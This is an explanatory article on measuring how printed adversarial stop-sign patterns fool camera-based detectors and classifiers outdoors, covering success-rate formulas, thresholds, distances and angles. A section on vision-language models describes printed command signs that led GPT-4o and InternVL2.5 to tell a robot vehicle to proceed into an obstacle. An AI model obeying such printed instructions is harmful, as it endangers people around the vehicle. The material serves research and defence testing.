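# Outdoor tests of printed adversarial traffic signs at distances up to 30 metres

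## What an outdoor test of an adversarial sign measures

An adversarial traffic sign has a computed pattern, printed on a poster or stickers, that is meant to cause errors in a camera-based recognition system. The system may miss the sign, mistake it for another sign, or report a sign that isn't there. An outdoor test measures how often this happens with a real print and a real camera in ordinary daylight, usually as the camera moves towards the sign from a few tens of metres away. Researchers have published such tests since 2017, most of them on stop signs. The headline result is nearly always a percentage of video frames, which is different from the chance that a passing car would miss the sign.

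### How a camera system reads a sign

Traffic sign recognition is the part of a vehicle's software that finds signs in camera images and names them. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, found direct evidence of it in at least 13 of the 15 best-selling car brands in the United States. Pavlitska, Lambing and Zöllner (2023) note in their survey, *Adversarial Attacks on Traffic Sign Recognition*, that it relies on the camera alone, so no laser scanner or other sensor can correct a mistake.

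A classifier receives an image already cropped to the sign and returns a label. Its input is assumed to contain a sign, so it can mislabel a sign but cannot miss one. A detector receives the whole image and has to find any signs in it as well as label them. *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors* (Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues, 2018) tries to fool the detector YOLO v2, which divides the image into a grid of 19 by 19 cells and proposes five boxes per cell, 1,805 in all. Each box gets a score for containing any object and a score for each of the 80 kinds of object the model can label. The software discards boxes that score below a threshold, then removes overlapping duplicates.

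Researchers choose that threshold, and a lower one makes a sign harder to hide but produces more false alarms. Eykholt and colleagues ran YOLO v2 at 0.1, while *AdROD* (Wu, Guo and colleagues, 2026), a defence against adversarial patterns, uses 0.3.

Detectors come in two main designs. One-stage detectors, such as the YOLO family, locate and name objects in a single pass. Two-stage detectors, such as Faster R-CNN, first propose regions that might contain objects and then name what is in them. For a tester, this difference matters less than the one between detectors and classifiers, because a success rate against a classifier is weak evidence about a detector. As a car approaches, a sign grows and drifts across the image, so a pattern aimed at a detector has to work in one grid cell after another, whereas a classifier always gets the sign centred and scaled. Pavlitska and colleagues recount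 that in 2017 one group of researchers tried the printed stop signs then in circulation on two standard detectors and fooled neither. Patterns computed for detectors followed soon after and did work.

### What the pattern does

The recognition models are neural networks, which learn from examples what a stop sign looks like. Small, well-chosen changes to an image can make such a network give a wrong answer, and an adversarial pattern is a set of changes computed to do this. The changes can be too faint for a person to see when the image stays on a computer, but on a street they have to be strong enough for the camera to pick up. Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, made theirs look like graffiti.

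The adversarial pattern is applied to the sign either as a poster, which covers or replaces the whole face, or as stickers, which cover part of it. In the 2018 detector tests, the poster was a full-size print laid over a real stop sign, and the stickers were two horizontal bars, one near the top and one near the bottom. Eykholt and colleagues noticed that the detector began to find the stickered stop sign again at the end of the approach, as the sign and part of the sticker pattern slid out of the camera's view. This did not happen with the poster, probably because some of its pattern stayed in view for as long as the sign did.

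Attacks also differ in their goal. A hiding attack makes the system miss a real sign, and an appearing attack makes it report a sign that is not there. Some papers call these "disappearance" and "creation" attacks. An appearing attack does not need a traffic sign to work on. *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes patterns that pass for advertisements or street art and could hang on a billboard or the back of a van. A misclassification attack makes the system report a different sign from the real one, and it is targeted if the attacker chooses in advance which sign the system should report.

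A tester has to define success before calculating a success rate. In 2017 Eykholt and colleagues altered the arrow on a right-turn sign to make a classifier label it a stop sign, and photographed it from 15 combinations of distance and angle. The classifier labelled 11 of the photographs "stop", a targeted success rate of 73%. It labelled the other four "yield" or "added lane", which are also wrong. If any wrong label had counted as success, the rate would have been 100%.

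Tests also differ in what the attacker knew. In a white-box test, the attacker computes the pattern on the model being tested. In a transfer test, which many papers call a black-box test, the attacker computes it on another model and hopes that the two share a weakness. Transferred patterns usually succeed much less often. Outdoors, the 2018 poster hid the stop sign from YOLO v2, the model it was made for, in 72.5% of frames, and from Faster R-CNN in 40.2%. The stickers hid it in 63.5% and 18.9% of frames, respectively. Both detectors are old, so the percentages are a poor guide to current ones, but the gap shows why a success rate can't be interpreted without knowing which kind of test produced it. On a production car, whose software is closed, a transfer test is normally the only kind available.

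### One stop sign, from the printer to the percentage

Suppose a tester is evaluating a hiding attack that uses a poster. The tester prints the pattern at full size, fixes it over the face of a stop sign and mounts the sign beside an empty stretch of road. A car with a camera behind the windscreen starts 30 m away and drives towards the sign at 5 metres per second (18 km/h). The approach lasts six seconds, so at 30 frames per second the camera records 180 frames. The tester runs the frames through the detector and counts those in which it detects no stop sign. If there are 117, the attack succeeded in 65% of frames. The tester then removes the poster and films the same approach again. Without this clean control, the tester cannot tell whether the poster hid the sign or the detector would have missed it anyway.

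The numbers in that example are invented, but the arithmetic is what the literature uses. Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2018), in *Seeing isn't Believing*, write it as a formula:

frame success rate = (frames in which the attack succeeds ÷ all frames in the video) × 100

The 63.5% for stickers above is such a figure: 146 frames without a detected stop sign out of 230.

Eykholt and colleagues had used a stricter version in 2017, counting an adversarial image only if the classifier had correctly named the clean sign from the same distance and angle. The two versions can give different results at long range, where a detector often misses ordinary signs too. For example, in 100 pairs of frames from the far end of an approach, a detector might find the clean sign in only 40. If it misses the adversarial sign in 30 of those 40 pairs and in all of the other 60, the simple formula gives 90% and the stricter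 one gives 75%.

Studies also define success differently. Eykholt and colleagues (2018) counted an attack as successful when the detector reported no stop sign. Wu and colleagues also count frames in which the detector mislabels the sign or draws its box badly out of place, so their attacks have more ways to succeed.

Neither formula accounts for where along the road the detector failed. The detector found the stickered sign in 84 of the 230 frames, and it matters whether those frames were consecutive or scattered, because Wang and colleagues found that several production cars keep a detected sign in memory until they have driven past it.

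### Why a digital result does not settle the matter

The image the model receives outdoors differs from the one the attacker computed with, and pasting the pattern into stored images, though far cheaper, would miss these differences. Printers can reproduce only some colours and shift even those, and the camera then shifts them again. In *The Spectrum Strikes Back* (2026), where the attack used an infrared display instead of a print, even the red of a plain stop sign differed between the camera's image and the simulation, because of reflections and the camera's automatic colour correction.

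Distance has a larger effect, because a sign 30 m away looks a sixth as wide as it does from 5 m, so it covers about one thirty-sixth of the pixels and loses fine detail. Eykholt and colleagues found that their patterns failed when distance, poor light or a sharp angle left only the sign's shape, general colour and lettering visible. But the same loss of detail also weakens the detector. Zhao and colleagues' hiding attack succeeded in 89% of frames between 20 and 25 m and 70% between 10 and 15 m, averaged over four angles, while their appearing attack was more successful close up. Sunshine helped the appearing attack at short range but caused reflections that spoiled it beyond 15 m. The net effect would be hard to predict for a new pattern and a new model.

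A simulation can also be roughly right on average but badly wrong for particular views. *AdvScene* (2026) compared simulated and printed adversarial patches. Over all views, a simple simulation that transforms the patch within the flat image predicted a success rate of 51.7%, and the rate for real prints was 45.3%. For views from less than 1 m away and more than 45 degrees to the side, the simulation predicted 59.9%, but the rate for real prints was 0.2%.

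### Where the 30 metres come from

The 30 m figure is widely used largely because of a study that Wang and colleagues presented at a security conference in 2025. They rebuilt several earlier attacks on stop signs, printed them and tested them outdoors from 0 to 30 m in 5 m intervals. Success rates varied widely between intervals. They wrote that they chose the range "following the setups in prior works" and cited three papers.

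Jia, Lu and colleagues (2022) filmed outdoors from 0 to 30 m in *Fooling the Eyes of Autonomous Vehicles*, the only one of the three papers to reach 30 m. Zhao and colleagues stopped at 25 m. They argued that a car at 60 km/h needs about 20 m to brake on a dry road, so an attack that works only at shorter range proves little. Eykholt and colleagues (2018) began recording 30 feet (9 m) from the sign.

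Testing at up to 30 m is a loose convention in the research literature that no standard requires. In 2017 Eykholt and colleagues knew of no standardised way to evaluate physical attacks, so they proposed their own and began filming about 250 feet (76 m) from the sign. Test distances still vary. In *Multi-Task Consistency-based Detection of Adversarial Attacks* (2026), a test vehicle approached a printed stop sign from 50 m, and the sign fooled the detector at 25 and 20 m. In *Distilling Vision-Language Models for Robust Traffic Sign Perception in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), the farthest photograph of a stickered speed-limit sign was taken from 4.58 m.

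Testing out to 30 m makes the result comparable with those of Jia and Wang and their colleagues. But there is no good reason to stop there if the system can read a clean sign from farther away, because the test would then leave out the part of the approach where the car first sees the sign. Wang and colleagues started their tests of production cars about 50 m out for this reason.

### What the tester has to decide

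The tester chooses the system first, because it determines whether a sign can be missed entirely or only misread, whether the test is white-box or transfer, and how far away an ordinary sign becomes readable. The tester needs to know these things before choosing which distances, angles and speeds to cover. The next step is to decide which signs to print and what to record, including clean controls, which have to match the adversarial recordings in distance and light. The tester then defines the score, preferably before anyone looks at the footage, because a change of definition raised the right-turn sign's score substantially. The last choice is the number of runs, where a run is one complete approach to one sign. A single run can yield 180 frames, but they all show the same print in the same light, so they are far from being 180 separate tests.

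## Choosing the system under test

A printed adversarial sign's success rate depends on the recognition system it is tested against. Chen, Cornelius and colleagues (2018), in *ShapeShifter*, ran 15 photographs of one adversarial stop sign through several detectors. One detector found a stop sign in only one photograph, and another found it in all 15. Both were versions of Faster R-CNN trained on the same image collection, and they differed mainly in the network that extracts image features.

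Researchers were already arguing over the choice of system in 2017, and their argument is still a good guide to reading a published result.

### The 2017 dispute over cropping

Evtimov, Eykholt and colleagues (2017) presented RP2 (Robust Physical Perturbations), a method for computing patterns that keep working as the camera moves, in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Machine Learning Models*. This was the first version of the study in which a classifier mistook a right-turn sign for a stop sign. They assumed that a car has a detector to find the sign and a separate classifier to name it, and they attacked only the classifier, leaving detectors to future work. Their classifier could name 17 kinds of American sign, took images of 32 by 32 pixels and was right 91% of the time on ordinary test images. They cropped each photograph to the sign and resized it to fit. Depending on the pattern, the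 classifier labelled the altered stop signs as speed-limit signs in between two-thirds and all of the test photographs.

Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017) replied to Evtimov's group that October in *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs*. They ran the group's published photographs and drive-by videos, uncropped, through off-the-shelf copies of YOLO and Faster R-CNN. Both detectors found every altered stop sign in the photographs, and in the videos they found the posters and stickered signs about as well as real ones. Both did worse on small, distant signs, especially YOLO. When Evtimov's group supplied the videos at full resolution, YOLO improved and Faster R-CNN found even the distant signs, so the resolution of the footage matters as well as the model.

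Lu and colleagues published no frame counts. They considered the effects "so strong that there is no point in significance testing". Readers therefore can't tell whether the patterns made the detectors fail in a few per cent of frames or in none, but the videos rule out a failure rate as high as the classifier's.

Their explanation was that cropping had made the attacker's job easier. Suppose a stop sign is 300 pixels wide in a photograph from 5 m and 50 pixels wide in one from 30 m. If the tester crops both photographs to the sign and resizes them to 32 by 32 pixels, the sign has the same size and position in both, though the distant image may be a little less sharp. Cropping and resizing also undo much of the distortion from viewing a sign at an angle. A pattern may therefore fool the classifier at both distances without being tested at different scales.

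A detector has to draw its own box round the sign, and the box is seldom exact. The usual score for a box is the area it shares with the true box divided by the total area the two cover, and 0.5 commonly counts as correct. A box of the right size scores 0.5 when it is shifted sideways by a third of its width, because the shared area is two-thirds of a box and the total is four-thirds. The part of the detector that names the object may therefore be working from a badly off-centre sign, so the pattern also has to work in that position.

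Lu and colleagues suspected two other differences. An attacker needs to change fewer pixels in a 32-by-32 image, whereas each prediction in the YOLO version they described drew on at least 64 by 64 pixels. Detectors also use an object's surroundings, which a tight crop removes. Lu and colleagues didn't test these explanations separately, so their experiment shows that the signs failed against detectors but not which difference was responsible.

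In the final version of the RP2 paper, Evtimov and colleagues acknowledged that they had cropped by hand, and they tested looser crops. They reported two targeted success rates, 70% and 60%, which rose to 90% and 100% if any wrong label counted. Tight cropping was therefore not the whole reason the attack worked, but they still assumed that the car had found the sign.

Evtimov's group designed its signs to fool a small classifier. When Lu and colleagues tested the signs on two detectors, they were in effect testing whether the attack transferred. It did not, but this did not show whether a pattern made for a detector would work. Lu and colleagues had tried to make such stop signs in earlier work, but the patterns had little effect on the detector in outdoor video. Even so, they claimed only that nobody had shown a printed sign that fooled a detector, and gave reasons to doubt that one existed.

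### Patterns made for detectors

The doubt lasted about two months, until Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues published *Note on Attacking Object Detectors with Adversarial Stickers* in December 2017. They showed a real stop sign with two stickers that YOLO v2 detected only when the camera was close. They pointed out that a car that first detects a stop sign from a few feet away is probably too late to brake. The note contained pictures and a link to a short video, but no counts.

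In 2018, Eykholt and colleagues reported that their early patterns failed when the sign moved to another part of the image, much as Lu's group had predicted. They then computed patterns with the sign at random positions and angles. They filmed the printed signs over the last 30 feet (9 m), first in a laboratory and then outdoors. The table gives the number of frames in which each detector reported no stop sign.

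| Print and place | YOLO v2 (white-box) | Faster R-CNN (transfer) |
|---|---|---|
| Poster, indoors | 202 of 236 (85.6%) | 189 of 220 (85.9%) |
| Poster, outdoors | 156 of 215 (72.5%) | 84 of 209 (40.2%) |
| Stickers, indoors | 210 of 247 (85.0%) | 146 of 248 (58.9%) |
| Stickers, outdoors | 146 of 230 (63.5%) | 47 of 249 (18.9%) |

The choice of detector seemed to make little difference in indoor tests of the poster, but outdoors the two detectors' rates differed by 32 percentage points.

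Eykholt and colleagues wrote that they ran the same videos through both detectors, but the frame totals differ (230 and 249 for the stickers outdoors, for instance) and they did not explain why. They also gave no count for a clean sign, so the pattern may not have caused all of the misses. Their appearing attack, which they called preliminary, gave more erratic results. With printed stickers on a cupboard and an office wall, YOLO v2 falsely detected stop signs in 25% to 79% of frames, depending on the video.

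Chen and colleagues attacked Faster R-CNN directly and printed three stop signs. They wanted the detector to label one a person and another a sports ball, and to give the third any label except stop sign. The targets are odd because the detector, like the YOLO v2 in Eykholt's tests, was trained on MS-COCO, a public image collection whose 80 everyday classes include stop signs but no speed-limit or yield signs. Such a detector can miss a stop sign or label it a clock, but it can't label it a speed-limit sign. A tester studying confusions between signs therefore needs a model trained on several types of sign.

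The researchers photographed each print indoors from 15 combinations of distance and angle, between 5 and 40 feet (1.5 to 12 m) away and up to 60 degrees to the side. The detector labelled the first print a person in 13 photographs (87%) and the second a sports ball in 6 (40%), though it missed or mislabelled each of them in 14 (93%). The third print succeeded in 11 (73%). The detector missed or mislabelled fainter versions of the patterns in only 13% to 53% of photographs, and the researchers left these versions out of the outdoor test.

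For that test they put each print beside a real stop sign in a car park and drove towards the pair from about 200 feet (61 m), at 5 to 15 mph (8 to 24 km/h), with a phone filming from the windscreen. Faster R-CNN detected the real sign in every frame of all three videos. It labelled the "person" print a stop sign in 1 of 405 frames, and never did so for the other two prints, which were filmed for 445 and 367 frames. Filming the real sign in the same frame works well as a control because the two signs share the light, the camera and very nearly the distance. The footage also shows that a misclassification attack can turn into a hiding attack. The detector labelled the first print a person in 190 frames and detected nothing there in 214.

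These prints worked better outdoors than in the laboratory, the reverse of what Eykholt's group found. The viewing angles may explain part of the difference. The detector still labelled a print a stop sign in six indoor photographs, four of which were taken at 45 or 60 degrees. A car driving straight towards a sign reaches such angles only at the very end of its approach, if at all.

The prints were much less dependable against other detectors. Chen and colleagues ran the indoor photographs through seven other models. Six detected a stop sign in all 15 photographs of the third print, and the seventh did so in 12. For the "person" print, the number of photographs varied by model from 1 to 15. "Faster R-CNN" is therefore too vague a description of a system under test. A report should give the exact version, feature network, training data and input image size.

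### How the detection threshold moves a result

Researchers have set the threshold for discarding a box at very different levels. YOLO v2 had a default of 25%. Eykholt's group used that default in the December note and lowered it to 10% for the 2018 tests. Chen's group lowered a default of 50% to 30%. The copy of Faster R-CNN in Eykholt's transfer test had a default of 80%.

In an invented example, a detector gives an adversarial stop sign scores of 0.05, 0.08, 0.15, 0.18, 0.22, 0.28, 0.35, 0.45, 0.60 and 0.85 in ten frames. In ten matching frames, it gives a clean sign scores of 0.45, 0.55, 0.62, 0.70, 0.78, 0.85, 0.90, 0.92, 0.95 and 0.97.

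| Threshold | Adversarial sign missed | Clean sign missed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| 0.25 | 5 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| 0.5 | 8 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| 0.8 | 9 of 10 | 5 of 10 |

The same footage gives a success rate of 20% or 90%, depending on the detector's threshold. The 90% result is less impressive in one respect, because at that threshold the detector misses the clean sign half the time.

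Chen and colleagues described their lower threshold as a stricter requirement on themselves as attackers. It does make hiding a sign harder, but it makes it easier to get the detector to report a person, because weak detections then count as well. They published the score for each indoor photograph, so readers can calculate the effect. Four of the 13 "person" detections scored between 0.41 and 0.49, so at the default threshold of 0.5 the targeted success rate would fall from 87% to 9 of 15, or 60%. The third print's success rate would rise from 73% to 12 of 15, or 80%, because one of its four stop sign detections scored only 0.30.

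The threshold also makes Eykholt's transfer figures harder to interpret. If the researchers left Faster R-CNN at its default, it reported a stop sign only when the score reached 0.8, compared with 0.1 for YOLO v2. Scores from different models aren't on a common scale, so the two thresholds can't be converted into each other. Still, the high default probably made the signs easier to hide from Faster R-CNN, so the true gap between the white-box and transfer results may be wider than the one in the table.

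It is sensible to set the confidence threshold to the system's normal operating value before filming, keep it fixed, and save the score of every box, including discarded ones. Readers can then recalculate the result at other thresholds.

### What researchers test now

Many recent studies still use old detectors. *SwitchPatch* (2025) tested a stop-sign pattern meant to hide the sign only when a traffic cone stood nearby, using YOLOv3 and YOLOv5 from 5 m away. *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (Zhu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) used YOLOv5, SSD (from 2016) and Faster R-CNN (from 2015). The researchers computed their patch on YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN together, so only SSD gives a real transfer result. For printed patches on vehicles and people, they published example pictures but no success rates. Testing on old detectors makes a new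 result comparable with earlier ones, but it gives weak evidence about the software in a new car.

*Fool the Stoplight* (2025) is about traffic lights, but sign testers could use its method for choosing a detector. The researchers labelled 388 photographs of the actual light they meant to attack and compared six candidate detectors, with no attack, on a held-out part of the set. They used mean average precision, which runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when a detector finds more of the objects and reports fewer false ones. YOLOv7 scored 0.996 and the smaller of two RT-DETR models 0.993. In all three model families the larger version did worse, and the larger RT-DETR scored only 0.603. Choosing that model for its size would have meant testing the attack on a detector that already had trouble with red lights. The researchers also found that detection was reliable only from more than 6 m away, because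 at closer range the light looked bigger than the ones in the training images. A check without an attack should therefore cover both the near and far ends of the approach.

Classifiers that take cropped images are also still common. For *The Outline of Deception* (2025), the researchers printed signs on A4 paper, photographed them and gave the cropped photographs to a classifier of German signs. The infrared attack in *The Spectrum Strikes Back* targeted 12 classification models. *Distilling Vision-Language Models for Robust Traffic Sign Perception in Autonomous Vehicles* digitally compares four classifiers on the same RP2 images of German signs, which were computed on a fifth model. All four classifiers were at least 96% accurate on clean images, but only 50% to 67% accurate on the altered ones. Lu's objection applies to all three studies because none tested whether a detector would have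 found the sign.

Sometimes the system under test includes a defence. Wu and colleagues designed one that generates new variants of the detector for every frame, so the model changes while the car is driving. They distinguished between an attacker who computed the pattern on the undefended detector and one who knew everything about the defence except its random numbers. A tester has to state which of these applies, because a defence can do well against the first attacker and badly against the second. The defence also slowed the detector, from 66.9 frames per second to 5.4 when ten variants ran continuously on a small onboard computer. At that rate, the system would process about 32 of the camera's 180 frames during the six-second approach described earlier.

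### Printed words as instructions

Vision-language models, which take images and text and answer in text, can be attacked with a different kind of sign. Some experimental driving systems ask such a model what the vehicle should do next. Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025), in *CHAI*, used an automated search to find the wording and colours that worked best, then printed signs with readable commands. A vision-language model may treat a phrase such as "proceed onward" as an order, whereas a stop-sign detector cannot act on it.

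The physical test used a small robot vehicle with a second robot blocking its path, so the correct command was to stop. The attack succeeded if the model's command was to proceed. GPT-4o gave that command in 88% of cases with the sign on the obstacle, 92.5% with the sign off to one side, and 4% with no sign. For InternVL2.5, an open model, the figures in the same order were 54%, 42% and 17%. One GPT-4o answer mentioned the danger of a collision but still gave the sign as a reason to proceed.

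Neither model is current, so the percentages are weak evidence of how newer ones would behave. Burbano and colleagues attribute GPT-4o's greater vulnerability to its better ability to read text, so a more capable model may not be safer.

These tests also need a different control. On road-scene photographs that the researchers had kept out of the search, InternVL2.5 gave the answer the attacker wanted in 33% of cases with no sign present and in 51% with one. The sign therefore added 18 points, and reporting the 51% alone would be misleading. In the robot test, the researchers removed the sign for the control, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the words from the effect of an extra object in view. A blank sheet of the same size would have separated the two. The model can also give different answers to the same image and question, so the tester has to ask more than once. Because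 the answer depends on the question, the description of the system under test should include the exact wording of the prompt.

### What each kind of system can show

A test on a cropped classifier can show that a pattern survives printing and photography well enough to change a label. It is a good, cheap way to reject weak prints before closing a road for outdoor tests, but it can't measure a hiding attack. If the real system consists of a detector followed by a classifier, as Evtimov's group assumed, the tester can pass the detector's boxes to the classifier instead of cropping by hand, which answers most of Lu's objection.

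With a detector, the tester can measure both misses and wrong labels, and find out where on the approach they happen. Running the same footage through a second or third detector takes almost no extra work, and the results above are a strong reason to do so. But a detector is only one component of a real system. Eykholt's group noted that such a system would generally act on the majority of its predictions and not on a few frames, and Chen's group doubted that many safety-critical systems use a downloaded model that can recognise sports balls.

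Only a test on a whole vehicle shows what the driver would be told, but the tester cannot see the model, the scores or the threshold. If the attack fails, the print may have been poor, the pattern may not have transferred to the car's model, or other software in the car may have corrected the error. To narrow down the cause, the tester can mount a second camera behind the windscreen and run its footage through the detector the attacker used to compute the pattern. If that detector misses the sign, the print was good enough and the attack failed because of something in the car's own system.

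## Setting the distances, angles and speeds

A stop sign 30 m away can be 24 pixels wide in one camera's image and 91 in another's, because the width depends on the lens as well as the distance. Test distances in metres therefore mean little without a description of the camera. They also have to cover the stretch of road where a recognition error would change what the car does, and the length of that stretch depends on the car's speed.

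### From metres to pixels

The size of a sign in an image follows from similar triangles. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, an earlier study by the group that tested production cars, use the standard relation for a simple camera:

pixels across the sign = focal length in pixels × sign width ÷ distance

The focal length in pixels is half the image width divided by the tangent of half the field of view. For an image 1,920 pixels wide and a 60° field of view, it is 960 ÷ 0.577, or about 1,663 pixels. A stop sign on an ordinary single-lane road is 30 inches (76 cm) wide according to the *MUTCD 11th Edition* (2023), the US Federal Highway Administration's manual on signs. In the image, the sign is 1,663 × 0.76 ÷ 5 = 253 pixels wide at 5 m and 42 pixels wide at 30 m.

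Many detectors shrink the image before they process it. Reducing the image width from 1,920 pixels to 640, a common input size, divides every width by three, so the sign is 84 pixels wide at 5 m and 14 at 30 m. At 30 m, a sticker a quarter of the sign's height is then three or four pixels high. The table applies the formula to the same sign at 30 m with other equipment.

| Image width | Field of view | Detector input width | Sign as recorded | Sign at the detector |
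|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,920 | 30° | 640 | 91 pixels | 30 pixels |
| 1,920 | 60° | 640 | 42 pixels | 14 pixels |
| 1,920 | 90° | 640 | 24 pixels | 8 pixels |
| 3,840 | 60° | 640 | 84 pixels | 14 pixels |
| 3,840 | 60° | 1,280 | 84 pixels | 28 pixels |

Through the 90° lens, a sign at 30 m looks as small as it would at 52 m through the 60° lens. Doubling the camera's resolution gains almost nothing if the software still shrinks the picture to 640 pixels for the detector. Some software cuts the picture into pieces instead, which keeps the full resolution. Ma and colleagues cut each 2,048-pixel square image used to train their speed-limit detector into 16 overlapping squares of 640 pixels. A test report should therefore give the image width, the field of view, the detector's input size and how the software shrinks or cuts the image to that size.

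Measuring the focal length is safer than taking it from a data sheet, because many phones use only part of the sensor when filming. The tester can film a board of known width at a known distance and solve the formula for focal length. If a 2 m board 10 m away spans 333 pixels, the focal length is 333 × 10 ÷ 2, or 1,665 pixels. For their outdoor videos, Ma and colleagues chose a camera with the same focal length and resolution as those in Baidu Apollo, a self-driving system, so their distances apply to at least one real design.

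Sign size matters as much as distance. FHWA requires 36-inch stop signs on multi-lane roads and lists an oversized 48-inch version. At 48 m, the 48-inch sign is as wide in the image as the 30-inch sign at 30 m. The 60 cm posters that Ma's and Zhao's groups used for appearing attacks look as small at 30 m as a 76 cm stop sign at 38 m. Tests of small prints at short range rely on the same proportion.

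### Where on the approach an error matters

How late a car can detect a stop sign and still obey it depends on its speed, its delay in reacting and how hard it brakes:

stopping distance = speed × delay + speed² ÷ (2 × deceleration)

Road engineers use cautious values for reaction time and braking rate. FHWA's *Engineering and Technical Concepts* gives the official US design distances, which assume that a driver takes 2.5 seconds to react and then brakes at 11.2 ft/s² (3.4 m/s²), a rate most cars can manage on a wet road. It also gives estimates for an average driver, who reacts in 1.1 seconds and brakes about 60% harder. The last two columns of the table below are calculated for an automated system with a delay of 0.5 seconds, braking at 3.4 m/s² in the first and 7 m/s² in the second. The higher rate is realistic in an emergency, since FHWA says most vehicles can brake at 0.7 g (6.9 m/s²)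 or more.

| Speed | Design value | Average driver | Automated, gentle | Automated, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 mph (40 km/h) | 47 m | 24 m | 24 m | 15 m |
| 30 mph (48 km/h) | 61 m | 32 m | 33 m | 20 m |
| 35 mph (56 km/h) | 76 m | 41 m | 44 m | 25 m |

A 30 m test covers hard automated braking at all three speeds and, by the formula, at speeds up to about 39 mph (62 km/h). It does not cover normal stopping, because with the design values 30 m is enough only up to about 18 mph (29 km/h). TxDOT's *Sight Distance*, part of the Texas road design manual, divides stopping distance into reaction and braking distances. At 25 mph, the design driver travels 92 feet (28 m) before braking, so if a warning first appeared 30 m from the sign, that driver would start braking 2 m in front of it.

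Published ranges are often based on braking distance alone. Zhao and colleagues quoted 20 m for a car at 60 km/h, which leaves out the delay before braking starts. A delay of half a second adds another 8 m.

The 2023 study by Wang's group shows how much speed can change the outcome. They filmed printed stop signs outdoors from 45 m to 4 m and measured how often a detector found them at each distance. They then simulated a self-driving car that randomly missed the sign at the measured rates. One print, made for YOLOv5, hid the sign in at least 93% of frames beyond 20 m, 47% between 15 and 20 m, and 4% between 10 and 15 m. The simulated car crossed the stop line in all ten runs at 35 mph, eight at 30 mph, and none at 25 mph.

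The print and the detection rates were the same each time, so the difference came from the speed. Wang and colleagues put the braking distance at about 20 m for 35 mph and 15 m for 30 mph, which matches braking at 6 m/s² with no delay. At 25 mph the same assumptions give 10 m, so the car could still stop after the detector found the sign between 10 and 15 m.

An attack that hides a stop sign only at short range may not prevent a car from stopping. *SoK* (2022), a survey of attacks on self-driving systems, includes simulations in which patterns hid the sign well at short range, but the car still stopped because it was tracking the sign it had detected from farther away. The important distances for this kind of attack therefore run from the point where the system would first detect an unaltered sign to the last point where the car could still brake in time.

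The distances that matter differ for other signs and attacks. A speed limit takes effect at the sign, and Wang and colleagues found that the production cars they tested displayed a new limit only after passing the sign. Detecting a speed-limit sign 5 m before reaching it may therefore still be in time. An appearing attack can trigger needless braking wherever the false sign shows up, so its whole range matters.

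### Viewing angle on a straight road

If a sign on a straight road stands 3 m to the side of the camera's path, the angle between the road and the line from the camera to the sign is 6° when the sign is 30 m ahead, 17° at 10 m and 31° at 5 m. The tangent of this angle is the sideways distance divided by the distance ahead.

A sideways distance of 3 m between the sign and the camera's path is about right for a town. FHWA's *MUTCD 11th Edition* allows a sign in a business or residential area to stand 2 feet (0.6 m) from the edge of the roadway, and the middle of a 12-foot lane is another 1.8 m away. In rural areas the recommended gap is 12 feet (3.7 m), which puts the sign about 6 m from the camera's path. The angles are then 11° at 30 m, 31° at 10 m and 50° at 5 m.

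A sign seen at 60° from 20 m away would be 17 m to the side and only 10 m ahead. Such a sign would be on a side road, or one the car is about to turn towards. This angle is worth testing separately if the system is meant to read signs while turning, but the result should not go into the average for a straight approach.

Zhao and colleagues filmed from 0°, 30°, 45° and 60° at every distance from 5 to 25 m. Averaged over those distances, their hiding attack succeeded in 83% of frames at 60° and 60% at 0°, so including the wide angles raised the overall score. They also tested a clean sign, which YOLOv3 detected nearly as well from the side as from the front, so the high score at 60° was mostly due to the pattern. The score at 0° is more relevant for a car driving straight ahead.

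Eykholt and colleagues came closer to a real approach in their 2017 photographs. They photographed the sign at 45° and 60° only from 5 feet, at no more than 30° from 10 feet, and only from straight ahead at 25 feet and beyond. By trigonometry, none of these positions is more than about 5 feet (1.6 m) to the side of the sign. The angles vary with distance as they would for a car driving past, but the sign is closer to the car's path than most real signs are.

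The way the tester produces the angle also matters. According to Wang's group, earlier researchers moved the camera straight towards the sign and turned the sign to imitate a side view. Turning a sign by 60° halves its width in the image. When a car drives past a roadside sign, however, the sign faces along the road and stays parallel to the sensor of a forward-pointing camera. An ordinary lens therefore records an octagon with its normal proportions, and the octagon drifts towards the edge of the picture as the car gets closer. The side view still changes how the print reflects light. In the 2023 study, Wang and colleagues placed the sign at the roadside and filmed along the direction of travel, which is the better method for a straight road.

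The drift also limits the shortest usable distance. A camera with a 60° field of view covers 30° to either side, so a 76 cm sign standing 3 m from the camera's path starts to leave the picture about 6 m ahead and is gone by 4.5 m. A sign 6 m to the side leaves the picture between 11 and 10 m. Frames taken after the sign has left the picture must not count as successes for a hiding attack, because the detector had no sign to find. With such a camera, a bin from 0 to 5 m is almost empty, and the 253 pixels calculated for 5 m apply only to a sign nearer the car's path.

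The sign's height adds a smaller, vertical angle. In towns, FHWA requires the bottom of the sign to be at least 7 feet (2.1 m) above the ground, so its centre is about 1.2 m higher than a camera mounted at 1.3 m. From the camera, the centre of the sign is 2° above horizontal at 30 m and 14° at 5 m. Putting the sign on a low stand would remove this height difference.

### Speed and frames per metre

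Speed determines how many chances the system gets to detect the sign:

frames per metre = frames per second ÷ speed in metres per second

At 30 frames per second, a camera records 13 frames per metre at 5 mph, 2.7 at 25 mph and 1.9 at 35 mph. Over 5 m of road, it records 67 frames at 5 mph and about 10 at 35 mph. If the detector's frame rate is lower than the camera's, the detector's rate is the relevant one. The defended detector that Wu and colleagues ran at 5.4 frames per second would process two or three frames over 5 m at 25 mph.

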